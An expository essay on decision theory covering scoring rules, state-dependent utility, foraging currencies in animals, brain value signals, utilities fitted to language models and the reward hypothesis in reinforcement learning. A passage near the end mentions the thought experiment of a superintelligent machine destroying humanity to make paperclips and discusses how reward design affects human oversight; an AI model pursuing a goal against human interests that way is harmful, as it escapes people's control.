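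The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti turned to scoring rules because bets can give people a reason to misreport their probabilities. He had defined a person's probability for an event as the price at which they would either buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. Suppose a bookmaker who has to quote such a price believes that the event has a 40% chance but expects the customer to believe 60%. Quoting 50 cents leads the customer to buy tickets that the bookmaker thinks are worth only 40 cents. A scoring rule removes this incentive because the person reports a probability without trading with a customer.

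But it still has a currency. The woman will report the q that minimises

0.5 × 3 × (1 − q)² + 0.5 × q²,

which is 75%, even though she believes 50%. She isn't confused, and misreporting is in her interest. A large fine would hurt her most if her husband recovered, so she moves her forecast towards that state. Paying her in tickets for a prize draw would deal with any risk aversion about money, but the prize itself might still be worth more to her if he recovered.

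Seidenfeld works through a case with two currencies. A forecaster must give probabilities for three events, exactly one of which will happen, and pays a separate Brier fine for each forecast. The forecaster values a bet that pays $1 the same whichever of the three events it is on. A euro will be worth $1.50 if the first event happens, $1 if the second does and 50 cents if the third does.

| Event | Forecast for fines in dollars | Expected fine | Forecast for fines in euros | Expected fine |
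|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/3 | **$0.222** | 1/2 | €0.250 |
| Second | 1/3 | $0.222 | 1/3 | €0.222 |
| Third | 1/3 | $0.222 | 1/6 | **€0.139** |
| Total | 1 | $0.667 | 1 | **€0.611** |

The euro forecasts are the dollar forecasts multiplied by the value of a euro in each state, as in the company's repair. The expected fine in euros under these adjusted weights is the same number as its expected value in dollars under the original weights, so the forecaster can compare the two totals directly and would rather pay in euros.

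This preference comes from the shape of the Brier score. An honest forecast of p has an expected fine of p(1 − p), which is smaller when p is closer to 0 or 1, so the forecaster gains by using the currency that pushes the weights towards 0 or 1. If they could choose a currency for each event separately, they would use dollars for the first and euros for the third. The forecasts would then be 1/3, 1/3 and 1/6, which would look like a mistake because they add up to 5/6 instead of 1. If the forecaster instead made bets at their own fair prices, they would gain nothing by choosing a currency, because they value every such bet at zero.

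The second event has the same forecast in both currencies because the euro is worth an average of $1 whether or not it happens: $1 if it does, and an average of $1 over the other two events if it doesn't. In general, a forecast of an event is the same in two currencies exactly when the average exchange rate, by the forecaster's own probabilities, is the same with the event as without it. Fining someone in euros instead of dollars would have no real effect on their forecast of rain in Boston, but it could matter a great deal for a forecast of a European debt crisis. Agreement between currencies doesn't prove that the forecast is what the person believes, however. If dollars and euros are both worth three times as much to the woman when her husband recovers, she will say 75% in either currency.

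Some philosophers use scoring rules to measure how accurate beliefs are, with no money involved. Seidenfeld asks what the units of accuracy would then be. The same preferences between forecasts also fit any other probabilities that rule out the same states, if the unit of accuracy is changed to match. A philosopher could reply that a given distance between a forecast and the truth is by definition the same in every state. That seems right, but being wrong by that distance could still be worse in some states than in others.

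### Finding out what an agent believes

The simplest response is to fix the unit by convention. An economist can declare that a dollar has the same utility in every state and call the resulting weights probabilities. These weights will predict the agent's choices correctly as long as the agent faces the same states and cannot change their chances. However, an economist who declared the utility of a euro constant instead would predict the same choices with different probabilities. In the three-event example, one convention gives the first event a probability of 1/3 and the other gives it 1/2. Baccelli (2021), in *Expected Utility in 3D*, concludes that the standard axioms do not give subjective probability a foundation in behaviour.

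Another response is that we often know people's beliefs without looking at their bets. The doctor's 15% could come from a laboratory, and the woman could tell a friend that she thinks the odds are even. De Finetti, in a passage that Wechsler quotes, held that people's prior probabilities express their own beliefs and so cannot be unknown to them. But Rubin thought that even a person who followed his axioms might not know their own utility function. Asking people works well when they have thought about the question and have no reason to mislead. It is less useful to an economist who accepts only choices as evidence, because that economist wouldn't count the woman's remark to her friend.

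Suppose a homeowner values $900 if their house burns down as much as $100 if it does not. If a dollar is worth the same to them in both cases, they give a fire a 10% probability. If a dollar is worth twice as much to them after a fire, the probability is 1 in 19, or about 5%. Choices can reveal more when the agent can affect which state occurs, here whether the house burns down.

Suppose the homeowner keeps buying fire insurance until they would pay nothing for safer wiring. A fire would then leave them no worse off than no fire. If someone promises them an extra $1,000 should there be no fire, they will want safer wiring again. If raising the insurance payout by $500 makes them indifferent once more, $500 after a fire adds as much utility as $1,000 without one. A dollar is therefore worth twice as much to them after a fire, and their probability of a fire is about 5%.

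Karni builds a theory around bets of this kind, whose payoffs exactly offset the direct effect of each event on the agent. The theory adds actions that can change the chances of the events and signals that arrive before the agent acts, so that the agent's choices can identify these bets. The correct probabilities matter to an insurer for the same reason. The wrong probabilities and utilities may fit a customer's past purchases perfectly but fail to predict which precautions the customer will take after receiving new information. The insurer could then offer a policy that the customer gladly buys but that gives them too little reason to be careful.

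The woman can't affect her husband's recovery, so this method doesn't work for her. Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, uses a proxy instead, some other fact that is related to the state but that the agent has no stake in once the state is known. Suppose the husband is in a trial in which a fair coin decides whether he gets a new drug or an old one. The woman can bet on which drug he got, with all bets cancelled unless he recovers. Every payoff then occurs in the same state, so the value of a dollar drops out. If these bets show that she would give the new drug a 60% chance given recovery, and similar bets show 30% given no recovery, her probability of recovery, q, must satisfy

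0.6q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.5,

which gives q = 2/3. The method depends on finding a suitable proxy. It would fail if she thought the drug had no effect, because both figures would then be 50% and any q would fit, or if she cared which drug he got for some reason other than his recovery.

Economists still disagree about how much any such method can achieve. In *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, Baccelli (2019) reports that most researchers think the problem can be solved only when the agent can influence the state, and argues that it can be solved in other cases too. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) sets out a general strategy for recovering beliefs, but it requires preferences that choices alone don't reveal. The woman would have to say, for instance, whether gaining $100 with her husband well would mean more to her than gaining $300 with him ill. She may well have an answer,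 but her bets on the operation wouldn't reveal it, because they also depend on how likely she thinks each outcome is.

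## Do animals, people and language models compare options on one scale?

In winter, a small bird has to eat enough by dusk to survive the night, but looking for food exposes it to hawks. The biologists John McNamara and Alasdair Houston argued in 1986 that food and danger have a common currency, the number of surviving offspring the bird can expect to have. Birds that balance the two well leave more descendants, which tend to inherit their habits.

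### Pricing food against danger

McNamara, Houston and Collins, in *Optimality Models in Behavioural Biology*, call an animal's expected number of surviving offspring from now on its reproductive value. It depends on the animal's condition, such as its energy reserves, and it is zero for a dead animal. Let V(x, t) be the reproductive value of an animal with reserves x at time t. The value of taking action u is then

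H(x, t; u) = the average of V(reserves after u, t + 1),

plus any surviving offspring the animal produces in the meantime. The best action has the largest H, and this largest H is V(x, t).

Their example is a vole deciding whether to leave cover, but the same calculation works for the bird. Suppose that with 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 units of reserves, its reproductive value an hour from now would be 1.0, 1.6, 1.9, 2.0 or 2.0, respectively. An hour of hiding uses up one unit. An hour of feeding in the open adds one, but there is a 10% chance that a hawk kills the bird.

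| Reserves now | Value of hiding | Value of feeding | Risk of death at which they are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.9 × 1.9 = **1.71** | 47% |
| 3 | 1.6 | 0.9 × 2.0 = **1.80** | 20% |
| 4 | **1.9** | 0.9 × 2.0 = 1.80 | 5% |

The last column gives an exchange rate between food and danger. The hungriest bird should accept a risk of up to 47% for an hour's feeding, and the best-fed bird up to 5%.

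Biologists calculate reproductive values by working backwards. At dusk, a bird without enough energy for the night has a value of zero, and in the simplest model every other bird has the same positive value. From these values, biologists work out the best action for each level of reserves in the last hour of daylight, which gives the value of each level an hour before dusk. They repeat this step back to dawn. The same method can cover a whole winter. If spring is far enough away, the relative values of different reserves hardly depend on what the reserves will be worth in spring.

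Time can also be valued in food. Suppose a bird takes 4 minutes to fly between bushes, and has eaten 10√t units of food after t minutes at a bush. Its average intake is highest if it stays 4 minutes at each bush, which gives it 20 units every 8 minutes, or 2.5 a minute. After 4 minutes, the bush is also yielding 2.5 units a minute. The general rule is to leave once the yield falls to the average for the whole environment, because that average is how much food the bird could get per minute elsewhere.

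This rule assumes that the bird does best by eating as fast as it can. In *Foraging currencies, metabolism and behavioural routines*, Houston and McNamara (2013) found that no simple currency of this kind describes foraging if hard work also damages the animal's condition, though reproductive value still does. In *A general framework for modelling trade‐offs in adaptive behaviour*, Houston, Fromhage and McNamara (2024) use reproductive value as a common scale for energy, injury, death and reproduction, whereas earlier models had mostly dealt with two of these at a time.

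McNamara and Houston also defined the canonical cost of an action, which is the reproductive value the animal gives up by taking it:

V(x, t) − H(x, t; u).

For the bird with two units of reserves, hiding has a canonical cost of 1.71 − 1.0 = 0.71 offspring and feeding has a canonical cost of zero. Canonical cost has the same form as regret, but it depends only on what the bird can expect given its reserves, while regret depends on the actual state. Feeding therefore still has a canonical cost of zero even if a hawk turns up. The expected canonical costs of everything an animal does add up to the number of offspring it loses by behaving imperfectly.

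McNamara and Houston found that many cost functions fit the same behaviour, so an observer cannot work out these costs just by watching the bird. Suppose we add a point to the bird's total cost for each unit of reserves it loses, subtract a point for each unit it gains, and add a point at dusk for each unit it has left. If a dead bird's reserves count as zero, these adjustments always add up to the reserves it had at dawn. They raise the cost of hiding and lower the cost of feeding, but don't change which strategy is best for the day.

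Reproductive value is a scale for scoring behaviour, but an animal need not represent anything like it in its brain. McNamara and colleagues expect animals to use rules of thumb that work well in their natural surroundings. For example, birds often prefer to sit on the largest egg, and in experiments this leads them to try to incubate objects too big to be eggs. Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, suggest that evolution may likewise have given people a taste for symmetrical faces and a taste for high-calorie drinks without any ability to trade one off against the other. To find out whether an animal uses a common scale, we have to study how its brain makes choices.

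### Value signals in the brain

Many researchers have looked for such a scale with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. Typically, people lie in a scanner while they choose between goods or receive rewards, and the researchers look for areas that are more active when the person values what is on offer more. Levy and Glimcher (2012), in *The root of all value*, combined 13 of these studies. The responses to different kinds of reward overlapped in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the front of the brain.

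Bartra, McGuire and Kable (2013), in *The valuation system*, did the same for the whole brain with 206 studies and 3,857 participants. Of the 200 studies that found more brain activity for better outcomes, 56% found it in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and 73% in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain. Of the 77 that found more activity for worse outcomes, only 16% found it in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and 29% in the striatum.

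Winning $50 is more exciting than winning $5 as well as more valuable, so a region that is more active for larger wins might be responding to excitement. The studies of worse outcomes help to rule this out, because a region that responded to excitement would also be more active for large losses. The anterior insula, further to the side, seems to behave this way. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the front of the striatum mostly respond more to better outcomes, both when people choose and when they receive the result, and for money as well as for rewards such as food and drink. A later meta-analysis of studies in which people bid for goods, *Economic value in the Brain*, also found the most consistent activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex.

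A correlation like this shows that a region carries information related to value, but two goods can activate the same region without sharing a scale. Bartra and colleagues counted a study as agreeing about a location if it reported activity within 10 millimetres. A sphere of that radius has a volume of about 4 cubic centimetres, enough room for separate groups of cells that respond to food and to money. *Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category* also argues that overlap is consistent with a common currency but doesn't prove it. It cites two other studies as stronger evidence because they could use the pattern of activity for one category of goods to predict value or preferences in another.

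The brain might use a simpler rule, which is to find the attribute on which two options differ most and choose the option that is better on it. With two equally weighted attributes, this always gives the same choice as adding up the attributes, because the larger difference outweighs the smaller one. Walasek and Brown point out that brain activity can therefore correlate with utility in people who never calculate it. Neuroeconomists reply that the rule can't explain choices between very different goods, such as a meal and a film, because comparing the sizes of their differences would require a common unit.

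The neuroscientist Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and colleagues recorded from single brain cells in monkeys choosing between amounts of two juices. If a monkey likes one drop of juice A as much as two drops of juice B, its exchange rate is two. The researchers found three groups of cells in the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes. One group signalled the value of a particular offer, another which juice the monkey chose, and the third the value of the chosen offer. Comparing values would require these inputs and outputs.

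In *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022) tested whether the region takes part in the comparison by disturbing it with a very weak electric current. Two monkeys saw the offers one after the other, about 400 times in a session. The current came on during the first offer in 49 sessions and during the second in 42. The monkeys' choices became noticeably more erratic only when the current came on during the second offer, which was when they could first compare the two. The average exchange rate between the juices stayed the same, and the monkeys were no slower and made no more errors. In an earlier experiment, stronger currents had biased the monkeys' choices, as if they had changed the values.

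This is good evidence that the region helps to compare juices, but weaker evidence on whether the same cells could compare juice with safety or company. Other experiments suggest that animals can choose without the region. *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* reports that switching off the middle part in rats did not change their choices between foods. When researchers switched off the region in mice, however, the mice tended to repeat their last choice or favour one side. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* notes that several other regions carry value signals, and that interfering with them also affects decisions.

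According to Barack (2025), in *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology*, the main rival to the theory that the orbitofrontal cortex stores values is that it keeps track of what situation the animal is in, such as which rule currently earns a reward. Monkeys with damage there can still learn which objects lead to food, which is surprising if the region stores values. Normally, a monkey that has eaten its fill of one food switches to objects that lead to another, but monkeys with damage to the central part of the region tend to keep choosing objects that lead to the first food. Both theories can explain this, because the value of a food could be part of how the brain represents the situation.

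### Choosing without calculating values

In 2021 the neuroscientists Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv argued that the brain may not compute economic values at all. Part of their case comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. Some agents estimate how good each action is and take the best one. Others learn only a policy, a set of tendencies to act in certain ways.

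Suppose a rat can press one lever for food, with a reward of 3, or another for water, with a reward of 1. At first it presses each half the time, for an average reward of 2. A policy-learning rat becomes more likely to repeat actions that turn out better than average, so it presses the food lever more and more often, until it chooses that lever nearly every time. If the food had been worth 300, the rat would have ended up with much the same habit, so the habit doesn't record how much better the food is. Hayden and Niv's own example is rock, paper, scissors, where the best policy is to play each move a third of the time, but those thirds don't measure how good each move is.

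Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, replies that the rat does use a common currency, but uses it while learning. Rewards of 3 for food and 1 for water are already on one scale, and they determine which habit the rat acquires. This is correct, but it defends a weaker claim than the one Hayden and Niv attacked. A rat with only a habit has no exchange rate for judging a new combination of food and water. It would also keep pressing the food lever when full, until new rewards changed the habit.

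Unlike that rat, healthy monkeys switch foods when they are full without relearning the task, so they must use some up-to-date information about what each food is worth to them. This supports a role for value at the moment of choice, although a ranking of the foods would be enough to explain the switch. Hayden and Niv's objection is more convincing for routine actions, where speed matters and conditions rarely change.

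The brain may use both methods, but it can't directly compare their outputs when they take different forms. For example, a planning system might give option A a value of 12 and option B a value of 4, while a habit system selects B without assigning values. Sripada suggests that the brain instead compares the systems by how accurate, fast and effortful each tends to be. Experiments by the psychologist Wouter Kool and colleagues fit this idea. People planned more when accurate choices earned higher rewards, but only in tasks where planning improved accuracy. If they had been following a rule to think harder when more was at stake, they would have planned more in both kinds of task. So people seem to weigh the benefits of planning against the time and effort it takes, though this doesn't show that they compare A and B themselves on a common scale.

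Hayden and Niv also point to heuristics, or decision shortcuts. One is to pick the most important feature, rule out every option that lacks it, and repeat with the next feature until one option is left. The holidaymaker who first crossed out some hotels did something similar. Sripada concedes that people who use such shortcuts do not choose among the options directly by value, but argues that they learn by experience which shortcut is worth using. In one set of tests, a model that learned the benefits and drawbacks of different strategies fitted people's choices of strategy better than three simpler models did. But someone could choose a shortcut for good reasons and then follow it without working out how much rent they would pay for a shorter commute, so the critics are right about how people make decisions of this kind.

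### Do people have stable exchange rates?

Walasek and Brown go further and argue that people have no general scale of value. They think people compare things only with respect to some narrower value, such as how good a job candidate is at research. In their example, one candidate for a university post scores 62 on a measure of research citations and 4 out of 10 for teaching, and another scores 40 and 7. If research and teaching have no common scale, nobody can say whether a 22-point lead in research outweighs a 3-point lead in teaching. The selectors can choose by research alone, by teaching alone, or by counting how many comparisons each candidate wins.

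Counting wins requires only ranks, but the results can be inconsistent. Walasek and Brown illustrate this with three apartments that someone ranks on seven attributes.

| Attributes | Apartment 1 | Apartment 2 | Apartment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location, facilities, lighting | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| Rent, parking | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |
| Size, decoration | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |
| Total of the seven ranks | **13** | 14 | 15 |

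Apartment 1 has the best total. But if apartment 2 is no longer available, apartment 3 has a better total than apartment 1, 10 to 11, because it beats apartment 1 on four of the seven attributes. Comparing the apartments two at a time doesn't produce a winner either, because 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3, and 3 beats 1. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every method of combining rankings has some problem of this sort if it meets a few reasonable conditions. Walasek and Brown conclude that people who lack a common scale are bound to be inconsistent at times.

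People are inconsistent in similar ways. Suppose a panel is equally likely to hire candidate A, who has a good personality, or candidate B, who works hard. If a third candidate, S, is very similar to A, the two tend to split the support for a good personality. A's chance of being hired might fall from 50% to 25% while B's stays at 50%. Psychologists call this the similarity effect. Walasek and Brown say that such effects are hard to understand if people have a common currency, because a currency implies a fixed trade-off between personality and hard work.

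The similarity effect is fairly weak evidence for their view, since a panel could produce the same numbers if half its members always cared more about personality. The decoy effect, in which adding a plainly worse version of an option draws people to the original, is stronger evidence, because a group of people with different but fixed utilities would never show it.

Sripada replies that these effects refute only the economist's common currency, a utility function that summarises consistent preferences. In cognitive science, value is a quantity that the brain builds up while it decides. In one such model, attention moves at random between attributes. While attention is on hard work, B gains an advantage. While it is on personality, A and S both gain, and chance determines which of them gains more. The first candidate whose total reaches a threshold wins. The model produces the similarity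 effect even though all the totals are on a single scale.

This shows that inconsistent choices are compatible with a common scale in the brain. But in this model a candidate's total depends on who else has applied, so it can't give the panel a stable exchange rate between personality and hard work. A scale like this can determine a particular choice, but we couldn't use it to predict new choices from old ones, as we could with the nurse's utilities. Walasek and Brown's objection still stands on that point, and Sripada accepts that inconsistent choices of this kind break the axioms of expected utility theory.

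Walasek and Brown's own theory has difficulties too. If people used only the ranks in the table, they wouldn't care whether apartment 3 was $10 or $500 a month cheaper than apartment 1, but most tenants surely would. Walasek and Brown could reply that people also compare each rent with others they remember, and a rent that is $500 lower beats many more of those than a rent that is $10 lower. This is plausible, but it makes ranks behave much more like amounts. Walasek and Brown also cite evidence that what people pay to avoid pain depends strongly on how much money they have available, but Bernoulli's account of the utility of money already predicts some of this.

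One argument for a common scale is that it saves effort. A person would have to remember 4,950 exchange rates to cover every pair of 100 goods, but only 100 values on a single scale. A common scale is therefore a sensible design for a brain, but this doesn't show that people use one for every decision. Sripada treats whether they do as an empirical question with different answers in different areas, and the evidence so far supports this approach.

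### Utilities fitted to language models

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes and tested whether a utility function could fit the answers. They also tested whether the models valued lotteries at their expected utility. More capable models gave more coherent answers, and the researchers concluded that language models develop value systems that nobody deliberately programmed.

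A fitted utility function implies exchange rates. Suppose a model prefers a $2,000 donation over planting 100 trees, but prefers planting 200 trees over the donation. If each tree counts equally, a tree is worth between $10 and $20 to the model. More questions would narrow the range, just as the hospital narrowed down the nurse's utility for a family visit.

Mazeika and colleagues ask whether the models have values of their own or merely repeat opinions from their training text. A good fit to a utility function can't settle this by itself, because a model that imitated one consistent person would also fit one. The questions may also create some of the order that the researchers find, because a model that has to name one of two outcomes will seem to have a preference even when it has none.

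We can learn more by changing the wording, for example by listing the trees before the donation, describing the donation in euros, or letting the model answer that the two are equally good. If the implied price of a tree then jumped from $15 to $60, the utilities would describe little more than the model's answers to one questionnaire. People can also fail this kind of test, as prospect theory predicts. A stricter test would be to give a model a real budget to spend on trees and other projects, and see whether it buys trees at the price its answers implied.

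## Can one reward signal carry all of an artificial agent's goals?

The rat at the levers received a reward of 3 for food and 1 for water. Engineers train many artificial agents in much the same way. At each step the agent observes something, acts and receives a number, and over time it learns to collect as large a total as it can. In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single reward.

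The hypothesis makes two claims. The first is that a single utility function over histories can represent the agent's preferences, where a history is everything the agent observes and does. This is true exactly when the preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, because a history can be treated as an outcome. The second is that the utility of a history is a sum of rewards the agent receives at each step.

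Bowling and colleagues point out a cheap way to make the second claim true. After each step, the designer pays the agent the change in utility:

reward = u(history including the new step) − u(history before it).

If a history with no steps has a utility of zero, these rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. But calculating them may require remembering the entire past, which a real machine may not be able to do. The more useful version of the hypothesis is about Markov rewards, which depend only on the latest step.

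### The axiom behind additive rewards

Bowling and colleagues show that a Markov reward needs just one axiom beyond the usual four. Let t·A be the lottery in which step t happens first and a history drawn from lottery A follows. The new axiom, temporal γ-indifference, requires that each step t have a number γ, from 0 to 1, such that for all A and B

1/(1+γ) (t·A) + γ/(1+γ) B ~ 1/(1+γ) (t·B) + γ/(1+γ) A.

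If γ is 1, both sides are coin tosses between A and B, differing only in whether the extra step delays A or B. The agent must be indifferent between them, even if it likes A far more than B. If γ is below 1, putting t first shrinks the utility gap between A and B to γ times its original size.

To see why this makes rewards add up, let B be the history with no steps, with a utility of zero, and let r(t) be the utility of step t alone. Taking the expected utility of both sides and multiplying by 1 + γ gives

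u(t·A) = r(t) + γu(A).

If we apply this again to the first step of A, and so on, the utility of a history becomes r₁ + γ₁r₂ + γ₁γ₂r₃ + … For example, if each of three steps has a reward of 10 and a γ of 0.9, their utility is 10 + 9 + 8.1 = 27.1. Conversely, any agent that maximises such a sum satisfies the axiom.

The agent's preferences also determine the discount γ. If doing a job twice in a row is worth 1.9 times as much as doing it once, γ for that job is 0.9. γ can differ from step to step, and if it is 0 at one step, everything after that step is irrelevant.

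Unlike the nurse's utilities, rewards have a meaningful zero. Suppose a delivery robot loses 1 for each minute it takes and gains 10 for the delivery, with no discounting. A five-minute trip is worth 5 and a nine-minute trip is worth 1. Adding 2 to the reward for every minute makes the same trips worth 15 and 19, so the robot now does better by taking longer. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which trip is better, but adding a constant can, because the robot's actions affect how many times it collects the constant.

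An ordinary preference can break the new axiom. Imagine a household robot that has time for two jobs and should clean the kitchen (K) and the hall (H) once each, in either order. After cleaning the kitchen it should prefer the hall, and by the axiom

u(KH) − u(KK) = γ(K) × [u(H) − u(K)].

The left side is positive, so cleaning the hall must be better than cleaning the kitchen when the robot does only one job. But the same argument starting with the hall implies the opposite. No Markov reward can satisfy both conclusions, although a utility function can represent the preference by assigning 1 to cleaning both rooms and 0 to cleaning one room twice.

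The designer can solve this by letting the robot observe which rooms are dirty and giving it a reward of 1 for each dirty room it cleans. The reward again depends only on the latest step, because the robot's observations now include the relevant part of the past. Many violations of the axiom may similarly occur because the agent's description of its situation leaves something out.

Bowling and colleagues count one policy, or way of acting, as better than another if, from some point on, the agent always prefers the histories the first policy produces. A designer therefore can't prefer one policy to another because of what the robot would do in a room it never enters. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, call this definition natural but stress that it is only one choice. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, say that anyone who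 writes down a Markov reward commits the agent's goal to all five axioms, whether or not they suit that goal.

### A simpler version of the axiom

In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022), Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh had reached a similar result from a condition that is easier to judge. This condition, which they call memorylessness, requires that the past not affect how the agent ranks possible futures. They also consider two stronger conditions.

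| Condition | Requirement | Utility of step t followed by history h |
|---|---|---|
| Memorylessness | The past does not change the order of possible futures | r(t) + m(t)u(h), with m(t) above zero |
| Additivity | The past does not change how much better one future is than another | r(t) + u(h) |
| Path-obliviousness | Only the first and last states matter | φ(last state) − φ(first state) |

The proof of the first row uses the same step as the accountant's formula for pay and leave. If the agent ranks all lotteries over futures the same way with or without t, the two sets of utilities can differ only by a positive affine transformation, which multiplies by m(t) and adds the reward.

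The multiplier m(t) acts like γ but can be greater than 1, so a step can make everything after it count for more. Bowling and colleagues prove that memorylessness is otherwise equivalent to temporal γ-indifference. In general, an agent with memoryless preferences needs two numbers for each step, a reward and a multiplier, and a plain sum of rewards is enough only if its preferences are also additive. A constant discount is a mild exception, since a discount of 0.9 has the same effect as a 10% chance that the interaction ends at each step.

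Path-obliviousness suits chess or tennis, where only the result counts. It does not suit figure skating, where the judges score the whole performance.

### "Reward is enough" and its critics

Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton went further than the reward hypothesis in their 2021 paper "Reward is enough", arguing that intelligence and all its abilities could arise from maximising reward in a rich environment. In their example, an agent gets a reward of 1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to learn to recognise pebbles, understand the tides, persuade people to help and build a corporation. They thought a single reward could handle several goals because it "can represent weighted combinations of objectives".

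Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that an agent should receive a separate reward for each goal. One reason they give is that an agent that has learned about each goal separately can adjust almost at once if its owner's priorities change, while an agent that saw only the total reward would have to learn again. Another is that people could oversee the agent more easily, because it could report which trade-off it made and what it would have done under a different one. They imagine a parrot getting loose in an automated factory. An agent with separate rewards could notice that it had never weighed an animal's safety against lost production, and then stop or ask someone.

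These are good reasons to record each goal separately, even if the agent adds up the rewards before it acts. Vamplew and colleagues' argument from biology, that the brain's exchange rate between goals changes with hunger and thirst, is less convincing. The small bird in winter also had a changing exchange rate between food and danger, but both could be measured on the single scale of expected offspring. A reward can likewise depend on how hungry the agent is.

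Vamplew and colleagues also compare the pebble collector to a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine destroys humanity to make paperclips. The danger is real if the reward leaves out something that people value. But splitting the reward into parts helps only if the designer thinks of the missing part, and in that case the designer could also add a penalty to a single reward. They accept that separate rewards would not guarantee control of a superintelligent system.

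### What a weighted sum cannot choose

Their mathematical objection is that a weighted sum can never select some compromises. Suppose the household robot scores points for cleaning and for cooking. It can do one job all day, or split the day between them and lose some time switching.

| Policy | Cleaning | Cooking | Weighted sum, with weights w and 1 − w | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean all day | 10 | 0 | 10w | 0 |
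| Cook all day | 0 | 10 | 10(1 − w) | 0 |
| Divide the day | 4 | 4 | 4 | **16** |

Cleaning all day scores 5 or more if w is at least a half, and cooking all day scores more than 5 if w is lower. No weights make dividing the day the best choice, though a family that wants a clean home and a hot meal might well prefer it. Multiplying the two scores selects the divided day.

The doctor's choice of treatment rules did not have this problem because the doctor could randomise, but the robot can randomise too. If it tosses a coin each morning to decide between cleaning and cooking all day, it averages 5 points for each goal, more than the 4 it gets by dividing the day. Whether the coin toss is better depends on whether the two scores are multiplied before or after they are averaged.

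| | Divide the day | Toss a coin |
|---|---|---|
| Average scores | (4, 4) | (5, 5) |
| Average of each day's product | **16** | 0 |
| Product of the average scores | 16 | **25** |

If the family needs both jobs done on the same day, the coin toss fails every time, and the average of each day's product is the right measure. If meals keep in the freezer and cleaning can wait, the family may care only about the totals over a month, and the robot should then spend about half its days on each job.

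The product of the averages breaks the independence axiom. Cleaning all day and cooking all day both score zero by this measure, so independence implies that a coin toss between them is no better than either. But the toss scores 25. The family that thinks in months can avoid the conflict by treating a whole month as one outcome and multiplying the month's totals.

The product of the averages makes more sense if one resident cares only about cleaning and another only about food, because a coin toss then gives each a fair chance, as it did for the two patients who needed the same drug.

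### Goals that no Markov reward can express

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, examined three kinds of goal that people might want to give an agent. They count a reward as expressing a goal only if it ranks every possible policy in the right order, including the bad ones. If a reward only had to make one chosen policy the best, the task would be trivial, because the designer could reward the agent for each action that follows the policy. Skalse and Abate defend the stricter test by arguing that training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward must also compare imperfect ones correctly. This is a fair reason, though a designer could probably accept a reward that ranked the worst policies wrongly.

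Skalse and Abate consider rules that rank policies by the expected total of each of several rewards. A single Markov reward can give the same ranking only if the rule is equivalent to a weighted sum. Except in special cases, such as when the same goal always does worst, this excludes making the worst-performing goal as good as possible, counting how many goals reach a target, and maximising one goal subject to a minimum for another. They describe the result as a version of Harsanyi's theorem, but they needed a new proof because there can be infinitely many histories, and an agent's policies can produce only some of the lotteries over them.

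Markov rewards can't represent the usual forms of risk aversion. Suppose an agent earns a dollar on each of two days and its utility is the square root of its total earnings. The first dollar adds 1 to its utility and the second adds only 0.41, but a Markov reward must be the same on both days if they look the same to the agent. More generally, Skalse and Abate prove that if two Markov rewards rank all conceivable histories in the same order, each history's total under one is a positive affine transformation of its total under the other. That rules out square roots, logarithms and the other standard curves. The proof assumes a fixed discount of at least 0.5, a mild restriction because designers usually choose 0.9 or more.

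Skalse and Abate call the third kind of goal modal, because it concerns what is possible as well as what happens. Their example is an instruction to always be able to return to the starting point. In a known building, a designer could list every place from which the agent can get back and penalise it for entering any other, but no single reward works in every building. They argue that needing such a list defeats the purpose of reinforcement learning, which is meant for places the designer does not know in detail.

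### When a longer memory helps

A reward signal can express some of these goals if it can depend on the whole history. The agent with the square-root utility could receive 1 for its first dollar and 0.41 for its second. The household robot could receive the change in the product of its scores, so that a point of cooking is worth more when the robot has done more cleaning. Often the agent needs only a running total, not the full history. Abel and Ho cite research from 2025 that uses this approach for goals such as keeping a total within a given range.

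| Goal | Reward for the latest step only | Reward for the whole history |
|---|---|---|
| Clean each room once | No | Yes |
| Maximise the average square root of total earnings | No | Yes |
| Maximise the average of each day's product | No | Yes |
| Maximise the product of the average scores | No | No |
| Maximise earnings, with a limit on average near misses | No | No |
| Always be able to return, in any building | No | No |

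Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 ways of stating an agent's goal. They prove that giving every history its own utility is exactly as expressive as adding up several rewards over each history and applying some function to the totals. A single reward is enough if the function is unrestricted. They prove this by choosing reward values that give every history a different total, so the total identifies the history. Such a function would be a poor choice for training an agent, and they suspect that none of the most expressive methods is practical in general.

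A longer memory doesn't help when a goal limits an average. Imagine a driverless taxi that must average no more than one near miss a week and should otherwise earn as much as it can. Each week, plan A earns $500 with one near miss, plan B earns $900 with two, and plan C earns $100 with none. The taxi should prefer A to B, because B exceeds the limit. But a coin toss between B and C averages $500 and one near miss, while a toss between A and C averages $300 and half a near miss. Both tosses meet the limit, so the taxi should prefer the one that includes B. This reversal violates independence, so no utility function over histories fits the taxi's goal. Bowling and colleagues show that constraints of this sort can also violate continuity.

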